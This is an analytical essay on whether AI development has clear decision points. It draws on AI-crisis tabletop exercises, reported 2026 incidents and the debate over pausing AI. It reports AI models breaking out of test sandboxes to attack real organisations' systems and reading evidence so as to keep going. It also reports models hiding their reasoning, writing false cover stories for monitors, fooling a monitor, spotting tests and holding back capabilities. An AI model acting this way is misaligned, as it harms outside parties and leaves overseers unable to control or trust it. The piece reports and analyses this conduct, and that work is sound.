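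A scheduled review needs less precision. Anthropic's risk reports must explain how it decided "whether to continue AI development and deployment in light of the risks". They must also assess the risk that remains after safeguards, not just the risk each new model adds. So, on paper, at least one leading company regularly considers whether to continue or stop. The review happens after staff have started using the models. Two executives usually make the decision, and their company benefits from continuing. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help oversee the company, must give explicit approval only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' AIs are dangerous anyway.

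The timing of reviews matters more as research speeds up. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment whenever a model's effective compute, which combines computing power with gains in efficiency, had grown fourfold, or after six months of other improvements. The current policy relies mainly on the calendar, with extra analyses for significantly riskier models. In an illustration from version 3.4, effective compute grows 9-fold in a year at the normal rate of progress and 81-fold at double that rate. Between reviews six months apart, it would grow threefold at the normal rate and ninefold at the doubled rate. With a fourfold trigger, reviews would happen about every eight months at the normal rate and every four months at the doubled rate. They would therefore keep pace with the research if the company could still measure effective compute reliably.

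Even a well-timed review can fail if the reviewers treat earlier approvals as settled. NASA had an explicit chance to stop the Challenger launch the evening before. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, were worried about the cold and recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which seemed inconsistent with the company's earlier findings that damage to the boosters' O-rings was acceptable. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the recommendation, and NASA launched the next morning.

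## Tabletop exercises in which people play the decision-makers

A scenario's author invents both a crisis and everyone's responses to it. In a tabletop exercise, the organisers invent the crisis, but other people choose the responses without knowing how the game will end. Exercises can therefore partly test the objections to branch points, by showing whether players recognise a decisive choice when they face it or only afterwards.

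### How the AI Futures Project's exercise works

The AI Futures Project runs a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 players. It begins in April 2027 in the AI 2027 scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The team starts there because it considers this the last point in the scenario that comes anywhere close to a robust prediction. It expects major governments to consider extreme moves after that, and leaves those moves to the players.

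Steven Adler describes one session, run by a member of the AI 2027 team, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people took part. One played the US President, another played the President's Chief of Staff, and one person represented the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. Adler played the AI, which became more capable every round at the pace forecast in AI 2027. He rolled dice to determine the AI's values and got one that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity.

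The project has run more than 30 of these games, including the 25 or so that Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on for AI 2027. The games are now based partly on the scenario in turn, because players start from its version of April 2027 and follow its pace of progress, and a member of its team runs the game. A game that ends much like AI 2027 is therefore weak evidence that the scenario is realistic.

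### The missing tally of endings

At the end of the April 2025 MIRI essay, Harms asked Kokotajlo to compile statistics from his notes on how the games had ended. The team does not appear to have published any, and describes the endings only in general terms. Most games end with superintelligence. In some, governments fail to pay attention and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not others. Every game has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have a world war.

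A simple count of good and bad endings would be hard to interpret. Dice help decide whether the AI is misaligned, so the share of disasters depends partly on the odds the organisers choose. The organisers also vary the premises. One person who played two versions reported that humans won easily when the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI, but the AIs won easily when China's government was the competent and worried one.

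A record of each game's turning point would be more useful for judging branch points. For games with a misaligned AI, it could note when players first tried to slow down, what they knew at the time and whether the attempt worked. AI 2027's single fork would be a fair summary of the games if most of them depended on one decision in the same few months, but it would look more like a storytelling convenience if the turning points were scattered.

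### Two exercises with published findings

The designers of the game Intelligence Rising wanted players to explore possible futures and learn about catastrophic risks from AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions of any kind and decides which AI research to fund, without seeing the others' choices. The facilitator then works out the combined results.

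The teams compete to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll partly determines whether it is safe.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a shorter RAND exercise. Players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US President in a crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the scenario, a massive cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems around the world.

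| | AI Futures Project | Intelligence Rising | Robot Insurgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | More than 30 | 43 | 4 |
| Usual number of players | 8–14 | 8–12 | 10–16 |
| Length | 4 hours | About 4.5 hours on average | 2 hours |
| Time between turns in the story | A few months | Two years | One week |
| What determines the AI's behaviour | A player, with values set by dice | Dice and the facilitator | The written scenario |

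Robot Insurgency belongs to a larger series. RAND's Rich Girven counts 52 runs across nine AGI crisis scenarios.

### The announced choice and the earlier ones

In almost every game of Intelligence Rising, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy its AI the option to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. Many of these players knew the field well, and the company teams had often spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was.

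The players could hardly have missed this choice, so making a decision point obvious does not guarantee that anyone will slow down. But the rules may have discouraged waiting. Teams have victory conditions to meet, and several often reach radically transformative AI together on the final turn, when a team that waits has no later turn to use the extra time. A real company would have another month, and its executives would have to live with the consequences of a disaster.

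Players did sometimes pause earlier in the game, before anyone had built AGI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that this frequently led to better outcomes because it left time to check that the AI was safe, although they thought such caution might be unrealistic. But most players did not seem to notice that their early decisions would limit what they could do later. Government teams usually reacted to problems that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules while the companies were trying to automate jobs on a large scale.

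The early decisions mattered a great deal, but players paid more attention to the final one, which fits the hindsight objection fairly well. The finding that governments react too late partly reflects the game's design, because the designers built it so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments planned for them. Players were still free to plan ahead, but they seldom did enough.

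In Robot Insurgency, the most useful decisions come before the game starts. Players concluded that the United States should already have had backup systems for critical infrastructure and a detailed response plan. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines. The organisers asked some groups to work backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it. This helps with planning, but the players already knew what had gone wrong, like the students in Fischhoff's experiments who knew an outcome, so their answers can't show that officials would have recognised the need for these measures in time.

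### Three explanations for one attack

The first turn of Robot Insurgency tests the objection about ambiguous evidence more directly than anything in Intelligence Rising, where players mostly learn through a dice roll whether an AI is safe. All four RAND groups received reports of an attack but were not told who had carried it out, and players preferred very different responses depending on whom they suspected.

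If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down computer networks. The United States could not easily mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation. An official who thought the three explanations equally likely would have a two-in-three chance of choosing a response meant for the wrong attacker.

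Players asked for faster ways to identify the attacker, but they also looked for steps that would make sense whoever it was, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to disable dangerous robots. Players who could not rule out further attacks were more inclined to act aggressively and to accept disruption in order to prevent them.

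The second-turn briefing identified the attacker, and players in all four groups then considered cooperation with China vital. Better evidence had removed the main obstacle to choosing a strategy. Players wanted to attack the AI but still did not know how, and their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others thought this would make the crisis worse.

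The briefing gave players a definite answer after one week, much as the narrator of AI 2027 tells readers that Agent-4 is scheming. Real investigators might need months, or might never agree. Players' many requests for information may also partly reflect the purpose of the exercise, which the researchers had set up to learn what information and capabilities officials would want. Smith and colleagues list those needs in detail but do not tally the groups' final advice to the President.

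RAND's later work points to the same need. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes capabilities that include better biological surveillance, early warning and intelligence. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that governments had to rely on whatever information the AI developer chose to share. In AI 2027, the committee hears from the researchers who wrote the memo, but a government in the position of these European players might have to decide without hearing from the developer's researchers.

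The AI Futures Project's games can produce false alarms too. In one game, according to a participant, the American AI was aligned, but the other players did not know this. Whenever they tried to find out what it could do, it said it was holding back. They were horrified and assumed it was misaligned. Afterwards, the AI's player explained that the AI had been trying to ensure a smooth transition. This is only an anecdote, but neither ending of AI 2027 includes a false alarm of this kind.

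### Who could have stopped it

In Intelligence Rising, two or three people usually play an entire government or company, so each team can decide in minutes. But no team controls the outcome. If several teams deploy radically transformative AI on the last turn, the facilitator checks the safety of each system separately, and a single failure makes the ending a bad one.

Suppose two AIs each have an independent 70% chance of being safe. The chance that both are safe is 49%. If one team waits, the chance of a good result rises to 70%, but that team gives up its own victory and still depends on its rival's dice roll. Waiting can also leave a team vulnerable, since in quite a few games the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying.

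Governments sometimes took more control late in the game, as the argument about crises would predict. China's team could nationalise a company fairly easily, but the American team more often formed a partnership with one, and the company usually kept the final say over deployment. Only a few games produced a treaty to slow down or to develop the AI jointly, and when the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, at least one usually cheated.

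Robot Insurgency has a single committee, which can only advise the President. Neither could carry out the most obvious response, shutting down infected robots and vehicles, without help from the companies that made or used them, including some abroad. Players doubted that the government could organise a large shutdown at all. In the European exercises, Shamir and colleagues found that international negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis.

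One result from Intelligence Rising supports depicting branch points with few decision-makers. In early versions, the designers tried adding teams that neither did advanced AI research nor directly governed a company that did. These teams had few useful options and tended not to change the outcome much, so the designers concentrated on the most powerful governments and companies. Real power over AI may be similarly concentrated, but the game can't confirm this because its rules determine what each team can do. It also has no separate role for a company's employees, investors or safety staff, any of whom might block or force a decision.

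### Why a game makes decisions easier to see

Facilitators can announce a choice that nobody in a real company would single out. A manager might approve an AI's access to another computer system between two unrelated meetings. In an exercise, the facilitator describes the situation, asks the players what they want to do and waits for an answer. Smith and colleagues also gave players options prepared by fictional staff, so someone had already turned a confused situation into a list of possible actions.

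Players in a turn-based exercise must decide before the next round begins, and they see the results soon afterwards. This makes it easy to connect an action with its consequences. A company that approves small steps every week may have neither a deadline nor quick results.

Players also know that the exercise is about dangerous AI, so they will suspect the AI sooner than officials who are also dealing with a war and an election. In at least 25 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, whose members tend to be very interested in AI risk. In RAND's four games, current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest. These players probably found the stakes clearer than most real decision-makers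 would.

The samples are also small. If one group in five would choose a certain response, there is a 41% chance that none of four groups would choose it. Even the finding that no team delayed deployment is somewhat uncertain. If teams would delay in one game out of 20, there would be an 11% chance of seeing no delay in 43 independent games, and a somewhat higher chance if some games never reached that choice.

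Much of the evidence from Intelligence Rising also depends on the facilitators' memories, because they completed written reports on only 17 of the 43 games. The three facilitators whose recollections supply the findings designed the game and wrote the paper with one other author. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that facilitators may push the story in particular directions.

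Most of these features should help players notice important choices, so the cases where players missed them deserve more weight than the cases where players noticed them. The refusal to delay deployment is harder to interpret. The facilitators made that choice unusually clear, but the rules also gave players an incentive to take risks that had no real-life consequences for them.

### A result that would count against the critics

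An exercise could remove many of these aids. The organisers could hide one important approval among a dozen routine ones and let players postpone any of them. Players could ask for more evidence, but each request would use up time while rival teams kept working. The AI would be harmless in half the games, and neither the players nor the facilitator would know which games those were. After every turn, each player would write down which decision seemed most important so far, so that nobody could revise their judgement after learning the ending.

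It would seriously weaken the critics' case if separate groups kept naming the same approval as decisive before seeing its consequences. With thirteen approvals to choose from, random guesses would pick any particular one about 8% of the time. If half the groups picked the same one, that would be strong evidence that people can recognise a decisive moment without a narrator. The evidence would be even stronger if the players came from outside the AI safety community.

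Testing the objection about evidence would require another comparison, between games where the AI is misaligned and games where it is harmless. If players restricted the AI in 70% of the misaligned games and 20% of the harmless ones, they would be using the evidence well, even if they never had proof. If they restricted it in 60% of both, they would only be cautious, and a committee's vote to slow down would not show that it had understood the warning signs.

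## The safety incidents and pause debate of 2026

Players in a tabletop exercise know the danger is invented, but in the second half of 2026 people in AI companies and governments had to respond to real incidents, also without knowing how events would turn out. The year is only a partial test of the objections to branch points, because its AIs were less capable than Agent-4 and, as of early December, nobody knows which of the year's decisions will matter.

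### Models that entered real systems during tests

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began checking its own security tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that in three incidents among 141,006 test runs, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open.

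Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The oldest evidence had been in the company's files for about seven months, and Anthropic started looking only after a competitor's disclosure.

Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, August 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*; The Indian Express, September 2026, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

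The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a case of its own on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents taking sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine test. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reported that AISI counted 19 such actions and knew of no real-world harm. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that two of the actions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the activity.

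### Anthropic's second look at the same records

In July Anthropic judged that its three incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By its account, the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise. The newest of the three models stopped once it realised its target was real, which gave Anthropic "cautious optimism".

Six weeks later, on 9 September, Anthropic withdrew that account, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had since rerun the models from chosen points in the records and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the signs that the systems were real were clearer, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 individual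 results from the incident without the earlier context, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

Anthropic concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they recklessly pursued their task even when this could cause harm. The most reassuring fact in the July report was that one model had stopped of its own accord, but that model went on attacking in most of its reruns, so the original result may have been luck.

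This work resembles the interrogations of Agent-4 in AI 2027's slowdown ending, which nearly prove the case against it within weeks. The real investigators also made progress in weeks, but they settled less. They could not find a single root cause, and their readings of Mythos 5's internal activity only weakly suggested that its statements differed from what was going on inside it. In one reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30% of the time. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the 30% rate is weak evidence of how they would behave in the real world.

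The four incidents provide no conclusive evidence of scheming. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, no cooperation between copies and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, and described the behaviour as a more severe case of faults it already knew about. Someone already worried about scheming could point out that one of Anthropic's new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was real. A less worried reader could answer that another new system, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour. As in the Bayesian example about the committee, both could accept every finding and still disagree.

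The British test weakened the July explanation as a general account. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so a hidden connection could not have misled the model. The institute partly blamed its own test. Some tasks had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches, and the testers had not realised that models with alignment training needed to be told explicitly not to manipulate people. Even so, Cyber Daily reported that the institute saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" that went further than it had expected.

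On 23 October AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. When researchers replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested, so they may be better behaved or better at recognising tests. Anthropic's own review that month, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", stronger than anything Anthropic had said about its own four incidents.

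### The first responses

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). They then drew different conclusions about their most capable models. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety. The same month, Anthropic said it did not need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of the companies' usual roles.

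The difference did not last. On 1 September, about three weeks after news of the delay, OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra broadly. It said that the model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Within weeks Anthropic moved the other way, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models.

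Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *Fortune* quoted another insider as saying that more senior employees were more concerned, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Later that month the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those warnings closely resemble the ignored memos in the AI 2027 scenario.

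Outside the companies, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked countries for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety. Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate halt to advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. In Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied that such a halt could make an AI takeover more likely, and asked what the pause would be for.

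The White House chose self-regulation. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei said the accord was only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The voluntary accord falls well short of the committee that the White House sets up in AI 2027, and this gap supports Harms's doubts about Trump.

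### Staff who doubt their own models

By late November the debate had turned to unreleased models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The sources said the models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the humans monitoring it.

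These second-hand accounts are the evidence from 2026 most suggestive of scheming, and they are closer to Agent-4 than anything in the summer's disclosures. They are also much harder for outsiders to check, because they come from unnamed people describing tests that the companies have not published. The year's best-documented evidence concerns reckless behaviour.

The people Mills interviewed disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. An intermediate proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson said this would not be enough: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

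In AI 2027, too, the danger lies in internal use, and the committee votes on that rather than on a public release.

### Is it too early to pause?

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its foundation's board, argued on 16 November for stopping one kind of research immediately. Speaking as a private citizen, he told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if the industry did not slow down.

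Christiano expects that companies will need to slow down at some point during a rapid rise in capabilities, but a slowdown might not work by then, because China or another rival could steal the models or the methods behind them and carry on. He therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, so that a later slowdown could still work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he thinks this would take months, possibly six to twelve.

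Christiano also doubts that the companies assess risk and govern themselves well enough to notice when things start to go wrong. If he is right, waiting for a clearer warning is a poor plan, because the companies might miss it.

Eleven days later, Daniel Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who thinks it is too early to pause. Patel (2026) expected them to disagree more sharply than they did in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought that society needed a sensible plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it might need a treaty. Kokotajlo also corrected Patel's description of his view. He expects that humans will probably lose control within a couple of years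 unless the companies slow down substantially, but not that everyone will be dead by then.

The debate's headline argument is that "if we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake". This could mean that an attempt to pause might fail for lack of support and leave people less willing to listen the next time. It could also mean that a pause might begin and then collapse, because it would halt the progress that would have shown people why they needed it.

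Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt to arrange a pause today has a 20% chance of success, and that an attempt in six months would have a 50% chance because the evidence would be better. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that it will be too late by then. Waiting gives a 45% chance of success, compared with 20% for a single attempt now. Trying now and, if that fails, trying again in six months gives 56%. Waiting is therefore better only if a failed early attempt would cut the later chance from 50% to below about 35%. If the chance of being too late were above 60%, as someone who shares Christiano's worries about theft might believe, a single attempt now would be more likely to succeed than a single attempt later.

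There is some evidence that understanding can improve quickly. Mowshowitz describes several people who shortened their forecasts in November after METR reported on the pace of research inside Anthropic. One of them, Patel, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz was unimpressed, since the companies had been describing that pace for months. But the episode suggests that who reports the evidence can matter as much as the evidence itself, and outside evaluators could publish reports like METR's without waiting for a worse incident.

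KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, objects to the caution itself. She argues that the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little, and that a society that stopped would be unlikely to forget to start again. She also thinks that involving the public is less dangerous than many of her colleagues believe. Her argument is a better answer to the fear that a pause would never end than to the worry that a premature pause would be too short.

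### Many possible slowdowns

AI 2027's committee chooses between two options, but by December 2026 the word "pause" covered several different policies. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His main reason was that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he again argued for slowing down. He objected to treating recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation, as something a company either does or does not do. Companies have used AI for small improvements for years, and he wants the law to set a limit somewhere before AIs build their successors without human involvement.

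Dario Amodei proposed a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a short version as an experiment. It also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the waiting period but wanted a pause in all AI research and development as soon as possible, to allow time to reach an agreement with China.

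| Who proposes it | What would stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for itself | Using a new frontier model to improve future models | 14 days |
| Amodei, as a law | The same | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Christiano | Improving training algorithms | Until security is adequate, possibly 6 to 12 months |
| Lifland | AI research and development | Until a deal with China is reached or fails |

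These proposals would have very different effects. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by about two months, and the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is small because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they do not confirm each other.

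In AI 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive offers a compromise of extra safety work at almost full speed. On these figures, Anthropic's voluntary steps are closer to that compromise than to what the scenario's concerned researchers ask for. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Amodei would reply that a law could make the wait much longer and no company can slow the whole industry by itself.

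### Comparison with AI 2027

| | AI 2027, October 2027 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Odd test results and no known harmful act | Intrusions into real systems, with disputed causes |
| Disclosure | An employee leaks a memo to the press | Companies and a government institute publish reports, and staff later talk to journalists |
| Public reaction | Subpoenas, summits and foreign demands for a pause | Calls for a halt or guarantees, and a voluntary accord |
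| Body that decides | One committee of ten | Several companies, with governments holding some powers |
| Options | Keep using Agent-4, or slow down and reassess | A range from 14-day waits to a full stop |
| Deadline | A rival is two months behind and research moves a year in a week | None that everyone accepts |

The evidence in 2026 was stronger than the evidence in the fictional memo in one respect. Models had already done harmful things and the companies had records, so nobody had to infer from odd test scores that a model might do them. But the memo describes an apparent plot by an AI against its developer, and the summer's investigators found nothing like that. Informed people could agree about what had happened and still disagree about what it implied for a more capable model.

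Disclosure went better than in the AI 2027 scenario. In 2026, one company's disclosure prompted a rival to search its own records. The scenario does not allow for this benefit of having several leading companies. The secrecy that Mills describes came later and concerned unreleased models, which outsiders learn about only through leaks, as in the scenario.

Harms had expected only alignment researchers to care about escape attempts by AIs. The 2026 incidents were somewhat different, since Anthropic's models did not try to copy themselves out or deliberately escape. A senator, a senior UN official and the White House all responded, so Harms was too pessimistic about how much attention such incidents would get. Harms was more accurate about action, because two months after OpenAI's first disclosure, the American government's main response was to ask the companies to police themselves.

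No single body can decide for all the leading developers whether to continue, though each of the actors involved can make some steps harder. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on the 4th, and EU law lets it restrict a model's access to the European market. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (The Next Web, November 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*).

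The largest difference between AI 2027 and the 2026 debate may be that the real debate had no clear deadline. In AI 2027, the committee has to act quickly because Agent-4 will soon finish building its successor. In 2026, people disagreed about whether they had months or decades. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Christiano thinks that AIs able to overthrow a government could be a few months away. Mowshowitz argues that a good plan must work in either case, which rules out both waiting indefinitely for better evidence and committing everything to a 2027 timeline.

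### Two readings of the year

Critics of branch points can argue that 2026 largely fits their objections. Companies found alarming evidence, disagreed for weeks about what it meant, and took a series of partial measures that each left the next decision open. There was no vote on whether to continue. Someone looking back could name any of several months as the one that mattered, including January, when a model first entered a real system and nobody noticed.

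A defender of the scenario can reply that the decisive moment has not arrived. The vote in AI 2027 takes place when AIs already do nearly all of OpenBrain's research, a stage its authors now expect to be possible in 2027. Before then, the scenario itself would lead readers to expect partial measures and confusion. This defence is reasonable, but it will have failed if AIs come to do most of the research at the leading companies and nobody with authority over them has faced a choice between continuing and stopping.

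Another defender might say that the decision point is already here and is easy to recognise. Newspapers report on it, chief executives write essays about it, and identifiable people could act. Christiano thinks that if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on a pause, one would be reasonably likely to happen. These people have a real choice and know it, but no event forces them to decide, so they can keep debating until their own progress or a competitor's leaves them no choice.

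In Häggström's analogy, a driver heading toward a canyon can know that braking is possible without seeing the edge. In that sense, a decision can be clear without a distinct decision point. But people have to agree on how close the danger is, and Christiano, who sits on the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, admits that few people share his view.

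## AI 2040: Plan A and the use of branches in planning

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to the project's launch post, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Most people who called for a slowdown in late 2026 wanted a much shorter one that would begin within months.

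Plan A is a recommendation, and Thomas Larsen, who led the work, and his five co-authors say it is not their best guess about the future. Kokotajlo, one of the five, told Axios that it was still worth recommending what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, puts the authors' probability that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20%.

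Plan A recommends only its main policies, though, and predicts what would follow from them, so the story is a conditional forecast of the kind Sarma and colleagues ask for. Kokotajlo admits that readers find it hard to tell the recommendations from the predictions. In the story, the US government pays a dividend to its citizens, most of whom have lost their jobs to AI, and a smaller one to people abroad. Plan A recommends paying both dividends but only predicts that the one for people abroad would be smaller.

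### Five plans for one president

In *AI 2040*, AI is the leading issue in the 2028 US presidential election, and the candidates argue over what to do about it. The scenario sets out their options in a flowchart. It doesn't specify who wins, but whoever does will carry out the plan they campaigned on.

The first question in the flowchart is whether the United States should race China through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capabilities as AIs improve themselves. Three of the plans involve racing, and two replace the race with a deal.

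| Plan | What the United States does | Deal with China? |
|---|---|---|
| D, "default" or "do nothing" | Lets companies automate AI research as fast as they can | No |
| C, "burn the lead" | Slows its companies by a few months for safety | No |
| B, "fight China" | Slows its companies and also holds China back by force or pressure | No |
| A, a verified slowdown | Scales AI up cautiously while each side checks the other | Yes |
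| S, "shut it all down" | Stops the development of more advanced AI | Yes |

Under Plan D, companies put AIs in charge of their research, and the government puts AIs in charge of more and more military work. Plan C adds safety rules, but they have to be mild. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that American companies were about six months ahead of China, so a president who insists on staying ahead can spend only a few months on safety. Plan B is meant to create more time by slowing China too, with measures that range from strict export controls to cyber sabotage or military strikes.

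"AI 2040: Plan A" includes a short story for each of these three plans. In all three, negotiations between the United States and China fail because the United States will not let China verify American compliance.

Plan S would stop the race most completely, but AI 2040 favors Plan A, mainly because its authors doubt that a total shutdown would last. Kokotajlo says that if they came to believe governments could keep such a deal for decades, that would be a strong argument for something closer to Plan S.

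Plan A has four parts. The two countries prohibit intelligence explosions. They publish nearly everything about how their companies train AIs but keep customers' conversations private. This openness lets more companies and countries catch up, so no single one gains overwhelming power. Each side can destroy the new data centres if the deal collapses.

That last part deals with a danger the deal itself creates. The world would keep building AI chips during a slowdown, so a later race would go faster. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about ten times as fast. A race that would have taken a year in 2029 could then take little more than a month. "AI 2040: Plan A" therefore proposes kill switches that either country can use. As a cruder backup, the United States would build its new data centres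 in Mongolia and China would build its in Canada, where the other country could easily seize them.

The branches in *AI 2040* are policies to choose among, so a reader can compare what the same government could do with several months or with ten years. Those in *AI 2027* follow the two possible results of one committee vote and show that the vote matters. *AI 2040* also leaves out some choices. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the flowchart has no plan in which the United States simply behaves well and hopes that China follows. A reader of the launch post noted that it also lacks a plan in which the government takes over the AI companies, and thought that an angry electorate might well prefer that one.

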